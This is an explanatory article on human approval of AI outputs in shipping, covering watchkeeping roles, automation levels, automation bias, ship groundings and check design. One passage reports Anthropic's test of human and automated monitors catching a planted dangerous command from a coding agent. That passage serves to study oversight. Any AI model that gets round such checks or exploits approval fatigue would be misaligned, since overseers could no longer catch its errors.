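# Human approval of AI outputs on ships and in shipping offices

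## AI on ships and in shipping offices, and the ways a person can approve it

Shipping companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch for other vessels, suggest speeds and routes, write log entries, compare contracts and, on some ships, steer. Human approval means that a person accepts what the software has produced before it enters a record or sets something in motion. The point where this happens is called an approval gate, and the output, such as a draft log entry, has no effect until a named person accepts it. Maritime law already requires a human decision or signature at some of these points, and software makers and shipping companies choose to add others, but many AI outputs do not pass through a gate.

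The products are spreading. AskChief, an AI platform for the technical and safety staff of shipping companies, supported more than 100 vessels in under a year, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *AskChief Opens Platform to Wider Marker After Surpassing 100-Vessel Milestone* (2026). Most public information of this kind comes from vendors and their customers, and although it is a fair guide to what a product does, it is a poor guide to how carefully people check the output.

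### Who decides what

The master, or captain, commands the ship and is legally responsible for its safe operation. On an ordinary day the master approves the passage plan, leaves orders for the night and signs official records. International watchkeeping rules, which the Australian maritime regulator AMSA reproduces, also require the master to make sure the arrangements for keeping watch are adequate.

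The officer of the watch is in charge of navigation during a given watch. According to acts.co.za's *Principles to be observed in keeping a navigational watch*, this officer is the master's representative and has primary responsibility at all times for safe navigation and for obeying the collision regulations. Under the same rules, the officer should not hesitate to use the helm and engines when needed, and must keep a proper record of the ship's movements during the watch. So the person who receives most of the AI advice on a bridge can already turn the ship without asking anyone.

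The chief engineer heads the engine department. An older copy of the watchkeeping rules from the US Coast Guard's National Maritime Center requires the chief engineer to arrange a safe engineering watch in consultation with the master. The engineers run the machinery, move fuel and waste between tanks, and sign for what they moved.

The central body ashore is the Company, a capitalised term from the ISM Code, the mandatory international code on the safety management of ships. The Irish Statute Book's *Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management) Regulations, 1998* (1998) define the Company as the owner, or a manager or other organisation that has taken over responsibility for operating the ship. The Company's written procedures for safe operation are its safety management system.

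A superintendent works for the Company and looks after a group of ships from an office. MarineLink's *BIMCO and Hunit Pilot Self-Performing Standard Contracts* (2025) gives a fair example of the job, in which a superintendent checks three different systems to confirm that approvals, insurance and payments are in place as a ship nears a piracy area with a port inspection due at its next call. The designated person ashore has direct access to top management and monitors safety and pollution prevention on each ship, according to *Designated Person Ashore* on the seafarers' reference site Cult of Sea. A designated person would not normally approve a course or a log entry, but would want to know if nobody was reading them.

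The charterer hires the ship or its cargo space and decides where the cargo goes. MarineLink's *Misaligned Charter Terms Amounts to $110,000 Shipbroker Settlement* (2026) describes a dispute in which the contract gave the charterer five days to name the loading and discharge ports and confirm their order. A later change of order cost the charterer an extra $200,000, and the dispute ended in a settlement against a shipbroker. No AI was involved, but the case shows how much money can depend on a clause that someone read too quickly or did not compare with the clause in another contract.

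### Inform, recommend, draft, record, act

Some AI outputs only inform crews and office staff. Orca AI sells a watchkeeping aid that helps bridge officers keep track of surrounding traffic, and the containership company Seaspan expanded its use from small trials to 100 ships. Seaspan's managers ashore also used the system's data to study how captains handled arrivals and departures, and gave them feedback. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* reports that safety improved immediately, though its source for this is the executive who ran the rollout.

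The Japanese shipping group Mitsui O.S.K. Lines (MOL) has an informing system on shore. Since July 2026, an AI assistant in its fleet-monitoring centre has combined past voyage records with current operational data to identify risks to individual ships. MarineLink's *MOL, IBM Japan Launch AI Platform for Vessel Operations* (2026) describes its purpose as helping staff find critical incidents sooner and decide what to deal with first. The staff still make the decision, but the assistant influences which ship they look at.

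The software company Marcura offers an AI tool for contract review that marks risky clauses in a charter party (the contract for hiring a ship) and shows the wording behind each warning. It can point out, for example, that the terms on time allowed in port conflict with how the penalty for exceeding it is calculated. Marcura says a full review takes around six minutes in its internal tests. Contract software from the company Sea does a similar check, though it may not use AI for this. It highlights departures from the standard clauses of BIMCO, an international shipping association. BIMCO (2026) presents this check as a step to take before the parties finalise an agreement.

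A recommendation goes further, because it proposes a particular choice. The tanker owner Ardmore Shipping began installing units from the AI company DeepSea in 2025 to give its ships more up-to-date advice on speed and routing. The advice might be to slow down slightly into a forecast current, or to alter course an hour earlier than the crew might have done. *Bringing AI on to the bridge* (Strong, 2026) reports the views of Garry Noonan, Ardmore's innovation director, who values the lower delay in the data because it makes the guidance "worth acting on rather than something to second-guess". He also holds that a recommendation is useful only if the officer believes, from experience and observation, that it fits the real conditions. These two views conflict slightly, because officers should compare the advice with the sea they can see, and doing so means second-guessing it.

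Decision-support systems inform or recommend, and leave both the decision and the action to a person. Drafting systems instead produce text that the person would otherwise have written. SmartCon, BIMCO's contract platform, can turn a fixture recap (a short summary of the agreed terms) into a full draft contract. BIMCO advertises that the platform also checks for accuracy. BIMCO's *AI-generated contracts and clauses* (2026), however, warns that an AI-written clause may look convincing and still put a risk on the wrong party or leave out an important trigger.

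Text in a record counts as evidence of what happened. NAVTOR, a maritime software company, describes its digital logbooks as highly automated and AI-assisted, and more than 1,500 vessels have adopted them. MarineLink's *NAVTOR Launches New Version of Digital Logbooks* (2026) describes a new report that tracks the fuel, oily water, sludge and other liquids on board and keeps the figures consistent across several logs and reports. Manish Singh, chief executive of Maris Investments, told the trade publication Riviera that several applications already generate "everything from shipboard logs to emissions reports". The same sentence can be a draft in one program and a record in another, depending on whether it counts as evidence before anyone has accepted it.

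Finally, some systems act on their own calculations. On inland ships in Europe, ST Sailing Pro controls both steering and engine power while the captain supervises. The captain enters a destination and an arrival time, and the software keeps recalculating course and power as currents, water levels and locks change. Its maker, Shipping Technology, is testing it on several vessels, and the older version, which only steers, is on about 200. MarineLink's *Shipping Technology Launches ST Sailing Pro, Introducing Automatic Propulsion Control* (2026) reports that the extra fuel saving depends largely on the speed chosen shortly after departure, so any check should let the captain question that choice early.

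### From prior consent to no review

Engineers have had terms for these arrangements since the 1970s, when Sheridan and Verplank studied how people operate undersea vehicles from a distance. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The table lists the levels as later writers usually cite them, with the matching approval arrangement beside each.

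| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Full human control |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, then a short list, then a single suggestion | Decision support |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Prior consent |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to stop it, then acts | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Review after the fact |
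| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Review after the fact, if somebody asks |
| 9 | Acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person | Little or no review |
| 10 | Acts without reference to the person | No review |

Levels 5, 6 and 7 differ little when the person is paying attention, but they differ more when the person is asleep, busy or out of contact. Under prior consent, nothing happens until someone says yes. Under a veto, the system goes ahead unless someone objects before the time runs out. Under review after the fact, the output takes effect first, and a person later checks all of it or a sample. Later review can work well for a duplicated entry in a spares list, but it can't prevent a collision.

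Admiral, an AI agent from the fleet-management software company Helm Operations, is a clear example of prior consent. It entered beta testing with selected customers on 1 December 2026. Crews can use it by voice, even offline, to log work, and it can build a vessel's records from a shipyard's or previous owner's drawings and spreadsheets. It requires the user's confirmation before it takes an action, and it logs every action under that user's name, according to MarineLink's *Helm Brings Agentic AI to Maritime Operations with Admiral* (2026). The name in the log proves that somebody confirmed the action, but not that the person read the draft first.

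A single product can also combine several arrangements. In the pilot that BIMCO and the software company Hunit announced in December 2025, a signed contract becomes a program that carries out its own terms. According to MarineLink's description of the plan, the program runs sanctions and insurance checks in the background, obtains approvals from the parties concerned, and verifies that payments to agents are ready but on hold until someone permits their release. Because the checks run without anyone's consent but the payments require it, neither "automated" nor "human-approved" accurately describes the whole system.

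ST Sailing Pro fits the ladder less neatly. The captain approves a destination and a time once, and the system then changes rudder and power without further approval. After that, the captain can only override the system by taking back control. This resembles a veto, except that the captain has no proposal to consider and no chance to refuse a manoeuvre before the ship begins it.

Another weakness of a single ladder is that it treats a job as one thing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. A lookout aid does much of the acquiring and analysing and leaves the rest to the officer. Ardmore's routing advice extends to selecting an action, and ST Sailing Pro covers all four functions. They also write that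 automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

That division accounts for a kind of influence that the ladder misses. *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill* (Tsipursky, 2026) presents bridge crews with a situation in which an AI tool labels a nearby vessel as routine while a junior officer's own observation suggests otherwise. On the ladder, the officer has nearly full control, because the tool neither chooses nor executes anything. But the tool has done the analysis, and its label may be the reason the officer looks away. A confirmation button doesn't help here, because the officer has nothing to approve and has to disagree with a piece of information instead.

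The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines four degrees of autonomy for ships. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) lists them as a crewed ship with automated processes and decision support, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board, a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board, and a fully autonomous ship. These degrees describe a whole vessel and where its people are, so they are little help in deciding whether a log entry needs a signature, a question that arises at every degree.

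"Human in the loop" can therefore mean several things, and a buyer learns very little from the phrase unless the seller also says what the system does if that human does nothing. Yarden Gross, Orca AI's chief executive, promises in The Maritime Executive that the human in the loop will always be there, referring to officers with a lookout aid. Admiral's user, who must confirm each action, is also in the loop, as is the captain watching ST Sailing Pro steer. The phrase also covers remote operators, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish an operator who follows the incoming information and judges when to take over from one who stays on standby until the system asks for help. In a study of a very large ore carrier, the Korean company Avikus and its partners are designing a bridge with nobody on it during quiet ocean passages, so the person in the loop may be in another part of the ship. The ship's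 owner, Polaris Shipping, will take crew response times into account when setting the boundary between crewed and uncrewed periods, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. Singh, in the Riviera interview, asks for more than a human in the loop and wants operators "firmly in command", with training in when to override and when to accept.

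### One entry, from sensor to signature

An invented example shows the parts of a gate. Water, leaked oil and cleaning residues collect in the lowest part of a ship's engine room. An engineer pumps 0.9 cubic metres of this mixture into a holding tank, and the crew must record the transfer in the ship's Oil Record Book, an official pollution record. This ship uses an electronic record book, an approved system that replaces the paper one.

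A pump signal shows that the pump ran from 09:10 to 09:40, and a gauge shows the holding tank rising from 4.1 to 5.3 cubic metres. The software combines the two, classifies the event as a transfer of oily water, and subtracts the gauge readings to get a quantity of 1.2 cubic metres. It then drafts an entry with the date, the operation, the tanks, the quantity and the new total on board. The entry is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct, because the ship was leaning to one side and the gauge read high.

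The draft is not yet in the book, so an inspector who opened the book now would find no entry. The engineer who ran the pump opens the draft, measures the tank by hand, finds 5.0 cubic metres, and corrects the transfer from 1.2 to 0.9. She also checks that the software has named the right source, since the level in the holding tank would rise in the same way if the liquid had come from somewhere else. Then she signs, and the entry takes effect. The master later signs the completed page. Commercial logbooks already support this step. ABS Wavesight's *Paper Logbooks Could Be Costing Your Fleet More Than You Think* (2026), a sponsored article, lists electronic signatures, audit trails and user traceability among the features of the company's product. Such a trail can preserve her correction and the time of her signature, but it would also have preserved a signature if she had signed without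 measuring the tank.

Changing one setting would remove the gate. If the software filed the draft at midnight unless she objected, she would have a veto, and the wrong figure could go into the book while she was repairing a pump. If it filed the draft at once and a superintendent reviewed a sample each month, the error might stand for weeks or permanently.

The engineer also has to approve the number before any other document uses it. Logbook products increasingly share one figure among several documents. NAVTOR's new report, as MarineLink describes it, keeps daily operational reports consistent with pollution logs and with the reports that charterers and compliance departments require. This saves the crew from typing the same quantity repeatedly. But if the 1.2 goes into those other reports before the engineer reviews the draft, she will correct the record book only after the wrong figure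 has gone ashore.

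## What human reviewers catch and miss, and how the design of the check changes it

The engineer who corrected 1.2 cubic metres to 0.9 caught the error because she measured the tank by hand. If she had compared the draft with the gauge instead, she would have signed the wrong number in good faith, because the software took its figure from that gauge. Care and skill raise the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects, but even a careful reviewer will miss a plausible mistake if she has nothing to compare it with.

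### How a wrong draft gets through

Suppose the software gets one transfer in fifty wrong. If the engineer measures the tank for the first thirty drafts, there is about a 55% chance that all thirty are correct. Thirty correct drafts in a row feel like proof that the software works, and measuring starts to seem like wasted effort. Rare errors are also harder to see when they do occur. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for target objects in a laboratory task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

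An AI draft can also look right when it is wrong. A colleague who doubted a tank reading might put a question mark beside it, but the software prints doubtful and sound figures in the same format. Fluent text can mislead experienced people. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) describes an experiment with 758 management consultants that included a business problem the researchers expected the AI model to get wrong. Consultants who used the model on that problem were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those who worked without it.

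The engineer sees the software's figure before she has one of her own, and a first number tends to pull later judgements towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If she then measures 5.0 cubic metres where the draft implies 5.3, she may well suspect her own measurement. Time pressure also favours accepting the draft, since signing takes a second, measuring takes a trip to the tank, and she may have a broken pump to fix.

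Reviewers also lose practice over months. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on process plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task partly because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. The operator must watch for rare failures, which people do badly. Skill fades without use, yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Bainbridge also noted that if a computer decides faster, or from more information, than a person can handle, the person can't verify the decision as it happens and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

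Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It produces errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that the bias affects experts and beginners, both individually and in teams, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. A memo telling officers to check carefully is therefore unlikely to reduce the bias much.

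People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. A reviewer who rejects every draft catches every error but is useless, so a catch rate means little without the number of correct outputs the same reviewer rejected.

### Catch rates and team scores in experiments

One of the few published catch rates for AI approvals comes from programming. In its manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks for permission before running commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate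 was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to a ship. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with an automated check, and the testers had no project of their own to lose, whereas an engineer may have to explain her signature to an inspector. The fall over the session is more worrying for shipping than the exact percentage, because a logbook that requires confirmation of every field could produce the same habit.

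In ordinary use, according to Anthropic, people approve 97% of these permission requests. That rate would be healthy if 97% of the commands were fine. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Although some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than error, the contrast suggests that people think carefully about one substantial document and very little about a stream of small questions. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands through without asking. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue.

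Most experiments measure how well a person and an AI system perform together. This differs from the catch rate because it includes cases where the AI was right as well as cases where it was wrong. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of such experiments. In more than 95% of the systems it covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to an approval gate. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) extended the work to generative AI, which produces text and images.

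The table gives both sets of results as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average performances divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, 370 effect sizes, published 2020 to 2023 | 420 papers, 1,955 effect sizes, generative AI only |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
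| Person with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse, from 171 effect sizes |

People usually do better with AI than without it, but on average the pair does worse than the better of the two would alone. Adding a human reviewer therefore doesn't always improve the result. The reviewer lets some wrong outputs through and overturns some right ones, and where the AI is the stronger of the two, the harm from overturning right outputs can outweigh the benefit of correcting wrong ones.

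In one experiment in the 2024 analysis, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. In the same experiment, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone, compared with 73% for the AI and 90% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the software. The pattern held across their data. Where people were better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46, and where the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.

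For a shipping company, this makes who reviews an entry at least as important as whether anyone reviews it. The engineer with a measuring tape is like the people sorting birds, because she can find out something the software doesn't know. A clerk ashore who looks at the same entry without access to the tank is more like the people guessing at hotel reviews.

The averages should be read with some caution because about 85% of the 2024 effect sizes came from tasks where people chose among fixed options, and results varied widely between experiments. On tasks where people produced open-ended work, such as text or images, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by an effect size of 0.19, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from no gain. In the 2026 update, AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30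 papers at each stage. Neither analysis measures how often officers catch errors in drafted log entries.

### What navigators say and what they do

The maritime studies are smaller, and readers can easily mistake an opinion about AI for a result about safety. At Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022) put nineteen Swedish navigators, seven of them final-year students, on simulated bridges for *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*. The study tested Wärtsilä's Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM) software, which suggests changes of course or speed to avoid other ships. AIM calculates these changes from the collision regulations and the other ships' current courses, and assumes that those ships will all hold course and speed.

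Each navigator had about ten minutes to study a traffic situation involving three ships and write down a plan. An instructor then switched on AIM in the runs that used it, and the exercise began. This order let the researchers compare what the navigator intended, what the software suggested and what the ship did. In 40 of 55 comparisons, the navigator's plan was the same kind of manoeuvre as AIM's main suggestion, though often later and larger.

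Weber and colleagues then looked for signs that the advice had changed what navigators did. They judged an influence likely in 11 of 29 cases, because the navigator dropped a plan already written down and did what AIM had suggested. They found no influence in 16 cases and could not tell in two. Other navigators' unexpected moves could also have prompted some of the changes. The study doesn't show whether the new manoeuvres were better or worse, or how often navigators catch wrong advice, since the researchers planted none. In a separate comparison that included runs without AIM, navigators correctly predicted what another ship would do in only 48 of 109 cases and were roughly right in another 19.

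In the interviews afterwards about attitudes to AIM, one navigator called the software's agreement "a confirmation of my decision which felt good". Navigators tended to dismiss the tool, sometimes as dangerous, if its first suggestions clashed with their own plans, but they put up with odd suggestions later if the first ones matched. Early agreement is weak evidence that later advice will be sound, especially when traffic gets more complicated, so this tolerance could let a wrong suggestion through.

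*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports a survey run from the University of Antwerp between December 2025 and mid-April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents looked at still images of two traffic situations, first without and then with the output of a "maritime assistant", which showed how much speed and rudder had contributed to its decision.

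Respondents tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, and were neutral about statements expressing trust in it. Their trust did not differ measurably between the simple situation and the crowded one. Jirak and colleagues also found no significant link between trust and age or sea experience, although with only 66 respondents they could easily have missed a modest one. In written comments, respondents welcomed help with organising traffic information but worried about faulty sensors and dependence. One feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself".

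Respondents also tended to say that the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. They had little reason to change anything, because the Antwerp assistant was always correct and most of them had already read the situations as the researchers expected. Comparing their answers with the 11 cases in the Chalmers simulator therefore doesn't show that officers fail to notice their own suggestibility. To find out whether officers resist bad advice, researchers would have to give them bad advice and observe what they do.

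*Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support* (Aylward, 2022) drew on a wider group of 65 bridge officers and 16 operators of vessel traffic services, the shore stations that monitor and advise ships. Its evidence is mainly qualitative, so the thesis is a better source on how officers expect such tools to change their work than on how many errors they would catch.

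### Three groundings

Accident reports can show what happens to a check over several hours with a real ship at stake. The three accidents below involved satellite positioning, an autopilot and electronic charts rather than modern AI, and in two of them a person drew the bad route. They are useful because several people in each case had a chance to stop a wrong output, and investigators worked out why nobody did. Accident reports can't show how often checks fail, because when a check works there is no grounding to report.

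In 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston when it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board, in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traced the error to the GPS receiver. It had lost its satellite data and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading without accounting for drift. The receiver chirped for one second, then displayed "DR" on a small screen. It kept sending positions to the autopilot, which kept steering by them. The receiver could have triggered an external alarm, but nobody had connected it.

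The officers checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it on the chart, but they took the position from the GPS. The radar map, which showed the ship on its planned track, also relied on the GPS. The chart and the radar map agreed because they shared a source, which is also why the engineer's draft would have agreed with the gauge.

The ship carried a receiver for Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system independent of GPS. The chief officer testified that he compared the Loran-C and GPS positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with an error of at least 15 miles when the ship grounded that night. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, said he did not use Loran-C to verify the GPS.

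The chief officer had another chance at about 18:45, when he was looking for the buoy that marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The radar showed an object at about the time, bearing and distance he expected. Glare on the water kept him from seeing the object, but he took it for the buoy. When the master telephoned to ask about the buoy, the chief officer said the ship had passed it. The master asked whether he had detected it on radar, and he said yes, but neither mentioned whether anyone had seen it.

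The evidence became clearer after dark, when lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The red lights were probably on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the traffic lanes cannot usually see. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. He also told the master that he had sighted the next buoy when he hadn't. He testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". At about 20:42, the crew of a nearby fishing vessel tried to radio a cruise ship to say it was in an unusual place, but they got no useful reply.

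The master was an attentive second reviewer who visited or telephoned the bridge repeatedly that evening, but he looked at the same chart and radar map as his officers and relied on their word for the buoys. The depth alarm might have provided an automatic check as the ship crossed earlier shoals, but the crew had left it set at zero since Bermuda, according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the second officer's failure to act on the cues, the company's training and the design of the bridge system.

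In 2013 the tanker Ovit, carrying vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Italy, grounded on the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait. An inexperienced junior officer had used the ship's main means of navigation, an electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS), to draw a route straight over the bank. The master didn't check the route before departure, and the chief officer didn't check it when he took over the watch. The chief officer monitored the ship's position solely against the line on the screen, so his repeated checks confirmed only that the ship was following the unsafe route.

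The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) described several other missed chances to avoid the grounding in *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014). The chart was on an unsuitable scale, the safety settings were wrong and the ECDIS's audible alarm did not work. A deck cadet on lookout saw flashing white lights ahead through binoculars but did not identify them or tell the chief officer.

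On shore, an alarm sounded at Dover Coastguard 23 minutes before the grounding, when the ship's projected track entered a warning zone around the bank. The operator, who was unqualified and unsupervised, chose "authorise" from a menu, which silenced the alarm, and went back to a radio call with another vessel. The procedure for warning ships was only informal. This is a very clear case of a click replacing a check, because the operator had the right information in time and the software accepted the approval without requiring the operator to state what it was for. On the ship, the chief officer took 19 minutes to realise that he was aground, and at first thought that he had engine trouble.

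In 2016, the bulk carrier Muros grounded on Haisborough Sand, off the Norfolk coast, and stayed there for six days. The sandbank was on the chart (gCaptain, 2017). According to MAIB's *Grounding of bulk carrier Muros* (2017), the master had told the officer of the watch to revise the route on the ECDIS but never saw or approved the revision. The officer looked over the new route, but at an unsuitable scale, and he was probably not very alert in the early hours. The crew had ignored, overlooked or disabled the ECDIS's own safeguards.

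The master of *Muros* could have caught the error by checking the new route properly before the ship followed it. An approval gate would have helped, because nothing in the ship's approval process held the route until he had approved it. On *Royal Majesty*, another signature would have achieved little, since the people signing would have consulted the same wrong position.

### Changing the check

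One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's suggestion. A ship's officer, for example, would note which ship worries him and what he would do about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that designs which force people to think, including one that asks for their own decision first, reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation, though participants liked these designs less. The Chalmers navigators also wrote down their plans first, and in 11 of 29 cases they probably followed the software anyway. People who judge first can still be influenced, but their original plan can be compared with the final decision, and if the two differ, someone can ask why. An officer may not have time to write anything when another ship is already close.

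Showing the source beside each claim saves the reviewer a search. Marcura's contract tool does this by placing the clause next to each warning, which suits contracts because the clause is what the reviewer needs to check. On a ship, however, the source itself may be faulty. A link from the figure of 1.2 to the gauge readings would have made the engineer's draft look better supported without making it more accurate. A useful display would show which instrument supplied the number and whether a second, unconnected one gives the same reading. On *Royal Majesty*, showing the GPS and Loran-C positions side by side, with the distance between them, would have been more useful than a thoroughly documented GPS position.

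Highlighting changed fields instead helps reviewers who face a long document and don't know where to look. The master of *Muros* might have found the dangerous stretch of route quickly if the ECDIS had marked the part that the officer had redrawn, though he would still have needed to open it at a sensible scale. The weakness is that people stop reading whatever isn't highlighted, so they can miss an unchanged error, such as a wrong tank name that the software repeats from yesterday. Highlighting also wouldn't have helped much on *Ovit*, where the bad leg was part of the original plan. The case here for both source links and highlights is based on reasoning about how errors arise, so a company that buys them should measure whether its own reviewers catch more.

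One way to measure this is to plant known mistakes and count how many the reviewers find, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. This gives a catch rate, which approval rates and satisfaction surveys do not. It needs a fair number of trials. If a crew finds 3 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 38%. The method also covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, and obvious ones will make the catch rate too high. On a ship, the errors belong in a training copy, because one that slipped into an official record would make that record false.

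In Tsipursky's drill for bridge teams, the instructor plants an observation that conflicts with the AI tool's output. The trainee must state the output, what evidence would confirm or contradict it, what remains unknown, and when to call the master. The drill is still a proposal and has no results yet, but it practises the step that failed on *Royal Majesty*, where the second officer heard conflicting reports and never treated them as a reason to doubt the screen. Drills could also slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. The software engineer Martyn Thomas says more bluntly of automated systems that "we need to turn them off sometimes", a suggestion repeated in Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*.

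Two reviewers who each catch half of the errors will together catch three quarters if their misses are unrelated. But their misses are often related, because both trust the same display or each assumes the other has looked. The second reviewer also needs time to check. The safety management system of the cargo ship *Kaami*, which hit a shoal and became a total loss, required a second member of the bridge team to verify the voyage plan. MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Kaami* found that the way the crew worked on board did not leave adequate opportunity to do it.

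The second reviewer could also be software. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. People caught only six commands that the check would have allowed, so combining the two would have raised the share caught by barely half a percentage point. That result depends on a checker that is good at this task. A program that rereads the AI's draft cannot verify a tank reading unless it has a second sensor. Conventional checks can be enough in some cases, such as an alarm that compares the planned route with the charted depth, provided that nobody has switched it off.

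Explanations have the most mixed record. The Chalmers navigators wanted to know how and why AIM made its suggestions. But Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 update, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone than experiments without them, but the researchers call this analysis exploratory, and the two groups of experiments may have differed in other ways. Average scores can also rise while people catch fewer errors, if they accept more of the AI's outputs and most of those outputs are right.

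*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Explanations also take attention to read, and Zhang and colleagues propose adjusting what a system explains, and when, to the operator's state to avoid overload. The most useful explanation for a navigator is probably a short one that states an assumption he can test. If the system tells him "This course assumes that the ferry holds its speed", he can watch the ferry to see whether it does. A chart of how much rudder and speed counted in the calculation would mostly encourage him to approve the course without checking it.

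It may be better still for the person to do part of the job instead of inspecting all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that experiments with some division of labour showed larger gains, both over people alone and over whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. This evidence is also exploratory, and their 2024 analysis had only three experiments in which the researchers assigned separate subtasks in advance. For the Oil Record Book, the software could fill in the date, the tanks and the type of operation, and leave the quantity blank for the engineer to enter from her own measurement. She could not then approve a wrong figure by reflex, although on a busy day she could still copy a wrong figure from the gauge.

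## Deciding which AI outputs need approval first

Careful checks like the engineer's take time, so a company has to choose which AI outputs need them. In *Maritime AI*, a checklist from the law firm DAC Beachcroft, Waters and Ryan (2025) advise shipping companies to set clear rules on when an AI system may act alone and when a person must stay involved. They give routine, repetitive, low-risk administration as an example of work that AI could do alone. Low risk is hard to judge, though, because a task can look routine until somebody works out the consequences of a mistake. Waters and Ryan also cite research by the firm Thetius, which found that most maritime companies were piloting AI but only 11% had the policies to govern it.

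### Questions to ask, in order

A company should begin by looking for a rule that names a person who must decide or sign. If there is one, the output needs that person's consent, whatever the estimated costs. An example is IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a non-mandatory code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships that took effect on 1 July 2026. Under it, a navigation system should not be able to use or change a voyage plan until the master has approved the plan and verified that it is correct. A contract, an insurer or the company's own safety management system may also name someone. In all these cases, the company only has to decide how thorough the check should be.

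The need for approval also depends on how large a loss an error would cause, whether anyone could undo it, and whether anyone would notice it. If software underpays a port agent's invoice by $500, the agent will complain within days, but an agent who is overpaid by the same amount may never mention it. Underpayments therefore tend to get corrected anyway, so whoever approves payments should concentrate on overpayments.

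The company should then compare the time a person needs to understand the output with the time left before acting on it becomes useless or dangerous. A contract clause can usually wait a few hours, but a warning about a ship crossing ahead may leave less time than an officer needs to look up, find the ship and work out what it is doing.

Finally, the company should ask what independent evidence the reviewer has, and whether it is ever good enough to justify overruling the software. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives an example from a plant where an alert indicates that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. An unnecessary inspection costs 750 shekels, and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. The alert is so much more accurate than the operator's judgment that the cheapest policy is always to follow it, even when the operator suspects a false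 alarm. The operator's decision then adds nothing to the alert, and the study's measure of the operator's responsibility is zero.

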